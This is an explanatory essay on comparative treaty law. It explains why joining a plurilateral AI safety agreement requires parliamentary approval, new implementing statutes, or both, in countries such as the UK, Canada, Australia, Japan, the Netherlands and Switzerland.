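# Why joining a plurilateral AI agreement requires new statutes in some countries but not others

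## How a state joins an international agreement and gives it effect at home

A plurilateral agreement is an agreement among a limited group of states that choose to join. For example, the Agreement on Government Procurement covers only the World Trade Organization members that opted in. Governments are now considering agreements of this kind on artificial intelligence (AI). When a group settles a text, its members rarely join at the same speed. One government can sign and start work right away, while another must first win a vote in parliament, pass a new act or wait for a decision by the European Union (EU).

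Most of the difference depends on two questions. The approval question is who may commit the state. In some countries the government can do so alone, in others it needs the legislature's consent, and in certain fields, including trade, the EU makes the commitment for its member states. The statute question is whether domestic law must change before the state can do what it promised. A state can usually send officials to a yearly meeting without changing its law, but a promise that every developer of a large AI model will report serious accidents to a regulator usually requires a legal change, unless an existing act already lets the regulator demand the reports.

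A vote that lets a government join a treaty is separate from a vote that puts a new duty on companies, and a country may need either one without the other. The two are easy to confuse because the same chamber often deals with both.

### From signature to entry into force

The international side of the process is much the same everywhere because states share one set of rules, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A "binding agreement" is the same thing, and a state that breaks one commits a legal wrong against the other parties. A non-binding instrument is a declaration, memorandum or arrangement that creates political commitments but no legal obligations between states.

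Whether an international text is binding depends on whether the states meant to take on legal obligations, not on its title. Foreign ministries try to make that intent clear through word choice. Australia's ministry, DFAT, lists "Agreement" as wording for treaties, and "Memorandum of Understanding", "Arrangement" and "Joint Statement" as wording for texts of less than treaty status. The AI Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights that opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is binding, but the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed by nine governments and nine companies on 9 November, is not. The Dutch government posted the declaration on Government.nl as a diplomatic statement. According to the UK Parliament guide to procedure, non-binding instruments can still carry significant financial commitments, and the British government has no duty even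 to tell parliament about them.

Signature usually shows support for the text. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a manual by the UN's treaty lawyers, calls this "simple signature", which imposes no positive obligations on the state. However, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids the state to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not join. The United States, for example, signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000 and told the UN in May 2002 that it did not intend to become a party.

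Ratification is the act, after signing, by which a state accepts a treaty's obligations. Canada signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in September 1995. The EU calls its own version "conclusion". Many countries also use "ratification" for the vote in their own parliament, but that vote has no effect between states. Under a treaty for which the UN Secretary-General keeps the records, a state commits itself only when its signed instrument of ratification reaches UN headquarters in New York.

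Negotiators can also let a state bind itself by signature alone. The handbook calls this "definitive signature" and describes it as common in treaties between two states and rare in larger ones. One exception it gives is a 1997 agreement on the periodic inspection of road vehicles. A country may join it by signing outright, by signing and ratifying later, or, if it did not sign, by acceding in a single step. A government that can commit the state alone may therefore sign outright, and one that needs its parliament's approval may sign first and ratify later.

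An agreement's obligations begin when it enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the sixty-fifth state ratified it. Canada, which had ratified earlier, had by then waited a year and a half. Negotiators may choose any trigger for entry into force. If they choose none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties delays it until every negotiating state has consented to be bound. In a small group, the member with the slowest parliament would then determine when the agreement takes effect.

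States can apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force or before they complete their domestic procedures, if the treaty or a separate agreement among the negotiating states allows it. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop by giving notice that it will not join. Provisional application helps when approval is late, but not when a government still lacks the legal power to carry out the treaty.

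### Why governments legislate before they ratify

The basic rule of treaty law, in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, is that a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify a failure to perform.

A government might ratify an agreement under which AI developers must report serious incidents to a national authority within three days, only for parliament to reject the bill needed to give it effect. If a developer then has an incident and does not report it, the authority has no power to compel a report, so the other parties receive nothing and the state is in breach. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state cannot excuse the breach by showing that its ministers tried to pass the law.

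The only exception in Article 27 concerns domestic approval of the treaty. Under Article 46, a state may challenge the validity of its consent if it gave that consent in manifest breach of a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. This might apply if a president ratifies without the legislature's consent where the constitution plainly requires it. The exception does not cover a government that followed every rule on approval and then failed to get its statute passed. Other states can reasonably be expected to notice who is allowed to sign, but they are not expected to check each other's statutes.

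So a cautious government wants its statute in place before it ratifies, and the gap between signature and ratification exists partly for this purpose. According to the UN's treaty handbook, the gap gives states time to win approval at home and pass any legislation they need before the obligations take effect, and there is generally no deadline for ratifying. In Canada, the *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament* of the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development requires any conflicting Canadian law to change before the country takes on a treaty's obligations. The British foreign ministry likewise wants legislation in place before the government ratifies.

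A treaty that needs a statute takes longer because the bill has to compete with everything else on the legislature's calendar. Some governments in a hurry ratify first and hope the legislature passes the statute later.

### Why "monist or dualist" is a poor guide

Lawyers traditionally classify countries as dualist or monist by how treaties take effect in their domestic law. In a dualist system, such as Canada's, a treaty changes domestic law only through a statute, so a Canadian taxpayer cannot rely on a tax treaty until Parliament has enacted it. In a monist system, a treaty in force is itself part of domestic law. In the Netherlands, the usual example, once the government has published a tax treaty, a taxpayer can invoke it in court against the tax inspector.

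Even in a monist system, only some treaty clauses take effect without a further statute. These self-executing provisions, such as a clause capping the tax on dividends at 15 per cent, are precise enough for courts and agencies to apply directly. A clause under which each party "shall take appropriate measures" to reduce some danger is too vague for a judge to apply, so it needs implementing legislation, which is a domestic statute that lets the state do what the agreement requires. Canada's Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1995 is a typical example.

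Whether a country needs a statute to carry out an agreement depends on what the agreement requires, as well as on whether the country is monist or dualist. For tax treaties, dualist countries need statutes and monist countries do not. But the Netherlands, a monist country whose constitution is about as favorable to treaties as any in the world, passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. The convention requires each party to forbid people on its territory to make or hold chemical weapons and to back the ban with criminal penalties. It leaves each state to set those penalties, so a court cannot sentence anyone under the convention alone.

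A licensing duty raises the same difficulty. If an agreement requires each party to license the training of the most capable AI models, someone has to receive applications, judge them against criteria, hear appeals and fine companies that never applied. The agreement can oblige a state to arrange this, but it cannot by itself create a licensing office or give it powers over companies. Both monist and dualist states need a statute for that, unless a suitable one already exists.

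The dualist label is also misleading because dualist governments join many treaties without passing new laws, when existing law already lets them meet their obligations. According to Canada's tabling policy, the government can accept the obligations in many treaties without new legislation. A senior Canadian trade official described one such case to members of Parliament in April 2010 (openparliament.ca, 2010). The government had put the treaty before the House of Commons for the required 21 days, but it brought no bill because carrying out the treaty needed no legislation.

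British implementing acts cover only the parts of a treaty that require a change in the law, according to the UK Parliament guide. Ministers can sometimes make that change by regulation under an existing act, which is far quicker than passing a new one. The need for a new statute depends on what each obligation requires and what existing law already provides. Whether a country is monist or dualist matters mainly for clauses that a court could apply as they stand.

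### Four combinations

Whether a state is monist or dualist also doesn't determine whether its parliament must approve a treaty. Canada and the Netherlands differ on both points. According to a Library of Parliament study of Canada's treaty process, the executive branch controls treaty-making, while Parliament often passes the implementing law. The House of Commons gets at least 21 sitting days to look at a treaty and may debate it, but the government does not need its consent. Under the Dutch constitution, treaties do not bind the Kingdom without parliament's prior approval, except in cases set out by statute. Comparing two kinds of agreement for each country gives all four combinations of whether parliament must approve an agreement and whether it must pass a law to implement it.

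| | No new statute needed | New statute needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can commit the state alone** | Canada: an investment protection agreement | Canada: a tax treaty |
| **Legislature must approve** | Netherlands: a tax treaty | Netherlands: the Chemical Weapons Convention |

A Council of Europe document on Canadian practice lists investment protection and tax treaties as categories for which officials may already have blanket authority to negotiate. For both kinds, cabinet then approves the text, a minister signs it, and the House has 21 days to consider it. A tax treaty also needs an act because it changes what people owe, which only Parliament can do in Canada. An investment agreement mostly limits how the government treats foreign investors, and ministers can comply with those limits without new powers.

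The tax treaty in the table needs a statute but no parliamentary approval in Canada, and approval but no statute in the Netherlands. Each government has to go to its parliament once, but the obstacles are different, and negotiators would have to deal with them differently. To avoid the Dutch requirement, they would need a text that Dutch law lets the government accept without a vote, or one that is not a treaty. To avoid the Canadian requirement, they would need to remove the clause that changes the law, which would leave very little of a tax treaty.

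The Dutch government needed two acts for the Chemical Weapons Convention, one to approve it and one to implement it. This does not have to take twice as long, since a government can send both bills to parliament together. The two steps are easier to confuse in the Netherlands because approval there usually takes the form of an act too. An approval act only allows the government to ratify. It creates no offences and gives inspectors no right of entry.

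### Middle powers and AI in late 2026

Here, a middle power is a state with real economic and diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Scholars disagree about which states qualify. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) prefer a test specific to AI: a middle power hosts no developer of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) but has some influence over how companies deploy them. France and Canada qualify because the models trained by the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere fall below the frontier, judging by estimated computing power. Kenya and Nigeria also qualify, though definitions based on wealth tend to leave them out.

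These states depend on models that others build and control. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) treats the episode as a warning about dependence. Safety is the other motive. In September leaders of some twenty countries and the president of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and shared incident reporting in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. AFP reported that the leaders were demanding binding measures, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Canada's prime minister raised the subject again in November, according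 to the Euronews headline *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

Most of these governments have little AI law to build on. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and that none of those jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. A middle power outside the EU that promised mandatory testing would therefore probably need a new statute, whether its system is monist or dualist.

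## Countries where the government can sign alone but only parliament can change the law

In the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Singapore and India, ministers can commit the state to a treaty without first winning a vote, whereas Germany, Japan and Switzerland put important treaties to the legislature for its consent. The first five took their rule from British constitutional law, and all are dualist, meaning that a treaty does not change domestic law until parliament legislates. Their governments could easily sign an agreement on mandatory testing of AI models, but would find it harder to get powers over developers from parliament.

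### The United Kingdom

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch in person and that ministers now use without an act of Parliament. The leading modern ruling on its limits is the UK Supreme Court's *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017). After the 2016 referendum, ministers planned to notify the EU on their own authority that the country was leaving. Gina Miller, a businesswoman, argued that they needed an act first. The court agreed by eight votes to three.

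The majority started from two rules. Ministers may make and end treaties without legislative authority, and the courts do not review how they do it. But ministers cannot change statute or common law unless an act permits it. These rules are compatible only because a treaty has no effect in domestic law. If it did, a minister could change contract law by agreeing new wording with a foreign government. The judges concluded that this dualist system "exists to protect Parliament not ministers".

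Leaving the EU was different because the European Communities Act 1972 had made EU law a direct source of British law, and withdrawal would cut that source off. Young found in *Brexit, Miller, and the Regulation of Treaty Withdrawal* that the Miller ruling raised more questions than it answered about leaving treaties. The ruling is clear that ministers decide whether to join a treaty and Parliament makes any change in the law.

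Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* gives the UK Parliament a chance to object to a treaty. By the late nineteenth century, governments usually laid treaties before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying them. After one government said it did not feel bound by this custom, Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister in the next government, promised in 1924 to follow it. The 2010 Act made that promise law. A minister must lay the text before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum and wait 21 days on which both Houses sit. If neither House votes against the treaty in that time, the government may ratify it. Neither House has to hold a debate or vote.

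A vote against the treaty delays ratification. If only the Lords object, a minister can lay a statement explaining why the government should ratify the treaty anyway, and the government can then ratify it. If the Commons objects, the statement starts another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can vote against the treaty again. The Act sets no limit on these rounds, so a Commons majority could block a treaty for as long as that majority lasted.

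Ministers can also avoid the wait in exceptional cases by ratifying first and explaining afterwards, unless either House has already voted against the treaty. The Act does not define exceptional cases, as UK Parliament points out in its procedural records. The Act's definition of ratification covers depositing formal instruments and giving notice that domestic procedures are complete, but not signature. An agreement that bound the UK by signature alone would therefore seem to escape the 21-day rule too.

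Part 2 does not oblige the government to change domestic law before it ratifies a treaty. British governments do so as a matter of practice, and the Miller judgment describes the best-known example. Ministers signed the treaty of accession to the European Economic Community on 22 January 1972. The implementing bill became law on 17 October, and ministers ratified the treaty the next day. For each of more than twenty later European treaties, Parliament passed a short act between signature and ratification.

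The 2010 Act exempts double-taxation treaties that the government can carry out by Order in Council, a form of ministerial legislation, under existing tax acts. Unlike Canada, Britain therefore doesn't need a new act for each tax treaty. Ministers cannot give themselves this power. The Miller judgment restates the rule that regulations are valid only if an act authorises them, even when both Houses have approved them.

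### Canada

The Canadian constitution has no clause assigning the treaty-making power. The federal cabinet holds it through the same British inheritance, and the House of Commons has a weaker position than its British counterpart. *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process*, a Library of Parliament study (Barnett, 2008), describes the tabling of treaties as a courtesy by the executive. Under the tabling policy the government has followed since January 2008, the House has 21 sitting days in which it may vote against a treaty. The vote has no legal force, and the prime minister can exempt an urgent treaty altogether. Mario Simard, a Bloc Québécois member, proposed a bill to write the waiting period into statute. He opened debate on it in October 2025, according to openparliament.ca, and MyParliament's *Bill C-228* (2026) lists it as defeated the following January.

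When a treaty needs an implementing act, the policy of Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development requires ministers to wait until the 21 sitting days have passed before introducing the bill. They may request the Order in Council that authorises ratification only after Parliament has passed the bill. British law allows the bill to proceed during the 21 days. In Canada, a non-binding instrument never needs an Order in Council, but one that makes a major change in policy still needs cabinet approval.

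Canada's greater obstacle is its federal system, which divides subjects between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures. In 1935 the federal government tried to use treaties to legislate on provincial subjects. That March and April it ratified three International Labour Organization conventions, which limited working hours in industry, established a weekly rest and provided for minimum wages. Parliament then passed three acts to apply them. The government admitted that the subject was ordinarily provincial, because the provinces have power over "property and civil rights", a phrase that covers most private-law matters. But it argued that the treaty obligations made the subject federal.

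The federal government had some reason to expect success. In 1932 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard Canada's final appeals, had upheld federal control of radio, partly because Canada had ratified a radio convention. But on 28 January 1937, in *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario*, known to lawyers as Labour Conventions, the same court struck down all three labour acts. Van Ert (2020), in *POGG and Treaties*, quotes the ruling's statement that, for dividing powers, "there is no such thing as treaty legislation as such". Under this rule, which still applies, whichever legislature has power over a subject also has the power to carry out a treaty about it. Otherwise federal ministers could take over any provincial subject by "making promises to foreign countries". The ruling left Canada with three ratified conventions and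 no valid statute to carry out any of them.

The Supreme Court of Canada has kept the rule, with some wavering. Strom and Finkle (1993), in *Treaty Implementation*, urged the Court to overrule Labour Conventions in favour of the Australian approach, which they considered more principled and realistic. In a passage quoted in Struthers's (1994) reply, they also claimed that Canada is the only federal state to divide the power to implement treaties so rigidly. Anderson (2009), in *Constitution Over Convenience*, defended the ruling. Without it, the argument goes, provincial powers would not be secure, because provinces would lose them whenever federal ministers signed an international agreement. The objection is that the federal government alone answers to other states for what the provinces do. For instance, a United Nations committee held Canada responsible for Ontario's practice of funding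 Catholic schools but not those of other faiths, although the constitution protects the Catholic schools' funding.

By policy, though no law requires it, Canada's federal government does not ratify a treaty that affects provincial law until all the provinces and territories support ratification. This can take decades, and Canada did not ratify the International Labour Organization's 1973 Minimum Age Convention until 2016. Negotiators can shorten the wait by including a federal-state clause. Some of these clauses let Canada accept only the obligations within federal power and promise its best efforts on the rest, while others let it extend the treaty only to provinces that agree. Either kind gives the other parties less than a full Canadian commitment.

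### AI duties under the Canadian rule

Many of the duties that an AI agreement might place on companies concern contracts, employment or consumer protection, which in Canada are mostly provincial subjects. If an agreement required employers to tell job applicants when an AI system had screened them, the federal Parliament could impose that duty on banks, airlines and the other industries it regulates, but each province would have to act for most other private employers. Rules on refunds for buyers misled by an AI service, and on what a developer's contracts with business customers must contain, would also fall largely to the provinces, although federal competition law already covers some misleading advertising.

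A requirement that developers insure against the harm their models cause might run into the same difficulty. On the day of the Labour Conventions ruling, the Privy Council also struck down a federal scheme of compulsory unemployment insurance, in *Attorney-General of Canada v. Attorney-General of Ontario and Ors* (1937). No treaty obliged Canada to pass that act, so the federal side argued instead that the compulsory contributions were a tax and that Parliament could spend the proceeds as it chose. The judges replied that the act was in substance an insurance law affecting the civil rights of employers and workers in each province. Calling the premium a levy would probably not save an AI insurance scheme either.

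Duties aimed at the most dangerous models are more likely to fall within federal power. Under the "national concern" doctrine, the federal Parliament may legislate on matters that were unknown when the provinces united in 1867 or that have since outgrown provincial limits. Van Ert shows that courts accept a treaty as evidence that a matter qualifies, but never as sufficient proof. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal act on this basis that set minimum national standards for carbon prices. The Centre for Constitutional Studies, a Canadian research institute, notes that few matters have qualified.

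By analogy, a federal lawyer could argue that frontier models are new, that their risks cross provincial borders and that one province with weak rules could expose the rest. The argument suits a narrow duty, such as reporting serious incidents involving models above a set level of capability. It is much weaker for AI as a whole, because employers, hospitals, shops and schools all use AI, and federal control of all those uses would displace much of provincial law. Parliament might also base a safety duty on its powers over criminal law or trade between provinces. Until a court ruled on such an act, ministers could not be sure they had the power to carry out what they had promised.

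The scope of an AI agreement therefore affects whether Canada needs provincial cooperation to carry it out. If the agreement's only duties on companies concerned the safety of frontier models, Canada might need one federal act. If it also covered hiring or consumer rights, Canada would need the cooperation of all ten provinces and, in practice, the three territories.

### Australia

In Australia, too, the executive makes treaties, and for most of the country's history parliament had no regular part in the process. Ducker, in *Joint Standing Committee on Treaties*, dates the change to May 1996, when reforms created a committee of that name with members from both houses. After signing a treaty and before ratifying it, the government tables it for 15 or 20 joint sitting days, depending on its category. All major treaties go to the committee automatically. The committee holds a public inquiry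 and recommends whether Australia should go ahead.

Australia's treaties committee has no veto. The Accountability Round Table, an advocacy group, complains in *Accountability Mechanisms* that the government can ignore the committee's advice and that implementing legislation "may never come". Yet the committee stage takes longer than the British or Canadian waiting period. In *Australia's treaty-making process*, the foreign ministry (DFAT) tells other departments to allow about eight weeks after negotiations for approval to sign, then four to six months for parliamentary scrutiny. Australia signed the High Seas Treaty, on marine life beyond national waters, in September 2023. The committee recommended ratification in October 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Treaties Committee recommends ratification of High Seas treaty* (2024). Under DFAT's process, any implementing legislation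 follows the committee's report, and both houses must pass it before the treaty enters into force for Australia.

Australia differs from Canada in who may pass that legislation. Section 51(xxix) of the Australian constitution gives the federal parliament power over "external affairs". In the Tasmanian Dam case of 1983, the High Court held that this includes carrying out treaties, even on subjects that otherwise belong to the states, as the Organization for the Study of Treaty Law explains. Tasmania wanted to build a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness on the World Heritage list. The federal parliament passed an act to stop it, relying largely on the World Heritage Convention, and the High Court upheld the ban by four votes to three.

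In *Victoria v Commonwealth* (1996), Australia's High Court upheld most of a federal act on wages and working conditions that rested on the external affairs power and, in large part, on conventions of the International Labour Organization. In *Labour Conventions*, Canada's federal government had not been allowed to do the same with conventions from that body.

The Australian power covers only acts that are a reasonable means of carrying out a treaty, and the treaty must be specific enough to direct what its parties should do. A clause under which each party "shall take appropriate measures" on AI safety would support less federal legislation than one that required incident reports within three days. Precise drafting thus helps the Australian parliament to act, whereas in Canada it does not move a subject from provincial to federal jurisdiction. The Australian parliament also has a broad power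 over trading corporations, which would cover most AI developers even without a treaty.

### India and Singapore

Article 253 of India's constitution lets the federal parliament make any law, for the whole country or part of it, to implement a treaty or a decision made at an international conference, even on subjects otherwise reserved to the states. In Canada and Australia, courts had to decide whether the federal parliament had this power. The Indian government can make treaties without parliament's approval. In *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel v Union of India* (1969), the Indian Supreme Court held that the government needs legislation only when a treaty restricts citizens' rights or changes the law.

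Article 253 of India's constitution covers decisions made at international conferences as well as binding agreements. Parliament relied on it to pass the Air (Prevention and Control of Pollution) Act 1981, whose preamble refers to decisions taken at the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, which produced a declaration but no treaty. An Indian government could perhaps use a declaration from an AI summit as the basis for a national act on a subject that the states would otherwise control.

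Singapore has no states or provinces, so nobody disputes which legislature may act. The cabinet makes treaties, and no rule requires it to present them to parliament. On 7 August 2019, Singapore signed the United Nations convention that makes mediated settlements between businesses enforceable across borders. Its parliament passed the implementing act on 4 February 2020, and the government ratified the convention three weeks later.

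| | Parliament's part before ratification | Who can legislate on state or provincial subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 21 joint sitting days; either House may object | The national parliament; the country is not a federation |
| **Canada** | 21 sitting days in the Commons, by policy only | The provinces |
| **Australia** | 15 or 20 joint sitting days and a committee report | The federal parliament, through the external affairs power |
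| **India** | None required | The federal parliament, through Article 253 |
| **Singapore** | None required | The national parliament; there are no states |

### How quick these systems are

When an agreement requires no change to domestic law, these governments can join fairly easily, but at different speeds. Britain's waiting period lasts five or six weeks when Parliament is in session, and longer if a recess interrupts it. The Canadian government needs one Order in Council to sign and another to ratify. Its treaty guidelines allow nearly six weeks for each, so with the 21 sitting days in between, the process takes about four months. In Australia, DFAT's estimates total six to eight months. A binding agreement on joint research between AI safety institutes would face roughly these timetables.

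When an agreement imposes duties on private companies, ministers can still sign early, but the country joins late because they hold back ratification until the act is ready. Canada ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention 32 months after signing it. That convention regulates private firms through licences, declarations and inspections, much as a strict AI safety agreement would. Singapore ratified the mediation convention less than seven months after signing it, but that convention required much less, because existing courts could enforce the settlements and Singapore did not have to build a regulator or inspect anyone.

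No constitutional rule sets the length of this second stage. A government with a firm majority can pass an urgent bill quickly. The British Parliament passed the act for the trade agreement with the EU in one day, 30 December 2020, and used it to set aside the 21-day rule for that treaty. Where the government does not control both chambers, it has to bargain. In 1988 the Canadian Senate refused to pass the bill for the free trade agreement with the United States. An election followed, and the new Parliament passed a similar bill soon afterwards. Australian governments seldom have a majority in their Senate, so they usually need votes from other parties to pass an implementing act, though not to sign the treaty.

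Members can also change the bill, as long as the changes are consistent with the treaty. Canadian members added a requirement for a yearly human rights report to the act for the trade agreement with Colombia. A bill on AI testing would probably attract many such proposals, because it would give companies and campaigners who had no vote on the treaty their first real chance to influence the rules. Each proposal takes time.

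Ministers could ratify before parliament passes the bill. In Britain, at least, the 2010 Act does not forbid this, but ministers would risk breaching the treaty if parliament then rejected the bill. Alternatively, parliament could pass a standing act that lets ministers carry out later agreements by order, as British tax law does for double-taxation treaties. The long delay would then happen only once, but members would have to accept in advance that ministers could impose duties on companies under agreements not yet written.

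## Countries where the legislature must approve the agreement

In Japan, South Korea, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, South Africa and Kenya, an important agreement cannot bind the country until the legislature consents. None of the nine puts every agreement to a vote. Most of their constitutions require this consent for agreements that need new legislation, cost the state significant money or make a major political commitment, and let ministers conclude the rest on their own.

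In these countries, a treaty that needs new legislation is one of those the legislature must approve, so whether an agreement needs approval often depends on whether it needs a new statute. If an AI agreement required developers to report serious incidents and no existing law let a regulator demand the reports, Canada's Parliament would need to vote only on the bill creating that power. Norway's parliament would also have to vote on the treaty, because the treaty needs a bill.

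### Agreements that need a vote

Article 73 of Japan's constitution lets the cabinet conclude treaties but requires the approval of the Diet, the national parliament, either beforehand or, depending on circumstances, afterwards. The text (*The Constitution of Japan*, 1946, Japanese Law Translation) does not list the treaties that need approval, and the omission was deliberate. 頴原's *日本国憲法の国会承認条約の範囲をめぐる政府見解の源流に関する一考察* recounts that the Foreign Ministry argued in March 1946 for limiting approval to three kinds of treaty. After talks with the American occupation authorities, officials chose to leave the question to be settled in practice. In November 1950 the head of the ministry's treaties bureau was still telling members of the Diet that "treaty" had a very broad meaning.

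Foreign minister Masayoshi Ohira gave a firmer answer on 20 February 1974. The lower house's foreign affairs committee had asked how the government handled exchanges of notes, a quick form of agreement in which two governments swap letters. Ohira's reply is in the Japanese Diet's *外務委員会議録* (1974), the committee's minutes. It named three categories of agreement that need approval, which lawyers now call the Ohira principles:

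- agreements on legislative matters, which oblige Japan to pass a new law or keep an existing one in force;
- agreements on financial matters, which oblige Japan to spend more than the budget or existing law already allows;
- politically important agreements, which settle basic relations between states and enter into force only through ratification.

The first category rests on Article 41 of the constitution, which makes the Diet the sole law-making body, and the second on Article 85, which bars the state from spending money without the Diet's authority. Without these rules, a cabinet could take over the Diet's powers by concluding a treaty that required a new law, because members could then reject the law only by putting Japan in breach. Mori (2019), in *The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan*, calls the formula extremely well crafted. Mori, who ran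 the ministry's Treaties Division from 2015 to 2017, adds that it has come under strain because the government now has to manage so many subjects by agreement.

Germany's shorter provision has a similar effect. Article 59(2) of its constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal act for treaties that regulate the federation's political relations or relate to subjects of federal legislation. Read literally, those phrases could cover almost any treaty, but the Federal Constitutional Court narrowed them in 1952, when the opposition Social Democrats challenged an economic agreement with France. The court held that a treaty is political only if it directly affects the state's existence, territory, independence or standing among other states, as an alliance does. A treaty relates to federal legislation if Germany can meet its obligations only by passing a federal act. *外交政策への「例外的」議会関与の判断枠組み* (磯村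 2020) treats the ruling as a test for when parliament may take part in foreign policy, which is normally the government's responsibility.

France and South Korea have longer lists of treaties that need the legislature's approval. Article 53 of the French constitution requires an act of parliament to ratify peace and trade treaties, agreements on international organisation, and those that commit state finances, change matters reserved for statute, concern personal status or transfer territory. Article 60 of South Korea's constitution, in KLRI's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties on mutual security, trade, important international organisations and limits on sovereignty, as well as those that bring "an important financial obligation" or concern legislative matters. An agreement that set up a permanent AI inspectorate might therefore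 need the Assembly's consent even if it placed no duty on any Korean company.

Under Article 26 of Norway's constitution, a treaty needs the consent of parliament (the Storting) if it is especially important or if carrying it out takes a new law or another decision of the Storting. Section 231 of South Africa's constitution is broader, requiring both houses to approve an agreement by resolution before it binds the country, unless an exception applies. In Kenya, an ordinary statute, the Treaty Making and Ratification Act 2012, requires parliamentary approval for all multilateral treaties, but for bilateral treaties only on listed subjects such as national security and the rights and duties of citizens.

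The Netherlands also requires parliamentary approval for treaties as a general rule, but the approval can be tacit. The government lays the treaty before both chambers, and it counts as approved after 30 days unless one-fifth of the members of either chamber (30 of 150 in the lower house or 15 of 75 in the senate) demand a full vote. An opposition minority of that size can therefore delay a treaty by several months, although it cannot defeat the treaty alone. Britain has a similar procedure, but delaying a treaty there takes a majority.

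In Switzerland, a treaty may also need the approval of voters. After the Federal Assembly approves a treaty, Article 141 of the constitution gives 50,000 voters or eight cantons 100 days to demand a referendum if it has no end date and no right of withdrawal, if it takes Switzerland into an international organisation, or if it contains important legislative provisions or needs a federal act to carry it out. Negotiators can avoid the first ground by including a withdrawal clause, and the second by not creating an organisation. A duty to test AI models would still fall under the third. Voters could reject such an agreement. In March 2021, they approved a trade agreement with Indonesia with less than 52 per cent of the vote, more than two years after the government signed it.

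In Germany, France and the Netherlands, these rules apply only to the parts of an agreement that the EU does not conclude on its members' behalf.

### Agreements that ministers can conclude alone

The exceptions cover much of what AI safety institutes do together. In the 1974 statement, Ohira said the cabinet may conclude an agreement alone if it can carry it out within existing law, the budget and treaties the Diet has already approved. Such an agreement counts as ordinary management of foreign affairs. If Japan's institute agreed to share test methods with a foreign institute, using its existing staff and money, the cabinet would not need to consult the Diet.

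Even when Japanese law already meets an agreement's requirements, however, the government may still need the Diet's approval, because the first Ohira principle also covers agreements that oblige Japan to keep a law in force. For example, if Japan already required developers to report incidents, an agreement under which the ministry shared those reports with other governments could stay within the exception, provided that the law let officials pass them on. But an agreement that required every party to maintain a reporting duty would need approval, because the Diet could no longer repeal the law without breaching the agreement.

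In the Judicial Yuan's *司法院釋字第三二九號解釋* (1993), Taiwan's constitutional court exempted agreements from legislative review if a statute authorises them or their content matches existing domestic law. The legislature could therefore help Taiwan join AI agreements faster by authorising a class of them in advance.

The German exception is for administrative agreements, which the government can carry out with regulations or instructions it already has the power to issue. Switzerland's exception is for treaties of limited scope, which are defined in a statute on the organisation of government. They include treaties that create no new obligations, carry out a treaty parliament has already approved, or deal with technical matters between authorities. The statute excludes any treaty that is open to a referendum or that involves a one-off cost of more than five million francs or an annual cost of more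 than two million. An agreement that required Switzerland to contribute three million francs a year to a joint testing centre would therefore need parliament's approval, even if it otherwise qualified for the exception.

Dutch law exempts treaties from parliamentary approval if they only carry out an approved treaty, or if they last no longer than a year and create no substantial financial obligations. The second exemption would suit a trial in which several governments agree to test models together for twelve months. The Dutch government could join at once, but it would need parliament's approval, either tacit or by vote, to make the arrangement permanent.

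South Africa exempts agreements of a "technical, administrative or executive nature" from parliamentary approval, along with those that require neither ratification nor accession. The government must still table them in parliament within a reasonable time. Kenya's 2012 act contains an almost identically worded exemption, but only for bilateral agreements. A technical arrangement between Kenya's government and one foreign AI institute could therefore be exempt from a vote, but the same text with ten parties would need one.

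### Why the title does not decide the route

In Japan and France, a government cannot avoid legislative approval by changing an agreement's title. Ohira said that most of the agreements Japanese cabinets conclude alone are exchanges of notes, but that the need for approval depends on whether the content falls into one of the three categories. French law distinguishes treaties, which the president ratifies, from agreements, which the government approves, but Article 53 applies to both.

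A South African court has enforced the requirement for legislative approval. In 2014 the government signed an agreement with Russia on building nuclear power stations, and the following year it tabled the text in Parliament as one that needed no vote. Two campaign groups sued. In April 2017 the High Court in Cape Town set the tabling aside because the agreement contained firm commitments with large financial consequences. An AI agreement that obliged South Africa to buy computing capacity or indemnify a foreign developer might meet the same objection, even if its title described it as technical cooperation.

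An agreement's form can also affect whether the legislature must approve it. The third Ohira principle applies only if the agreement requires ratification, and South Africa's exception covers agreements that do not. Taiwan's court held that anything called a treaty or convention, and any agreement with a ratification clause, must go to the legislature. Negotiators who want states to join quickly therefore have a reason to let them join by signature, but this will not save time if the clauses themselves require a new law.

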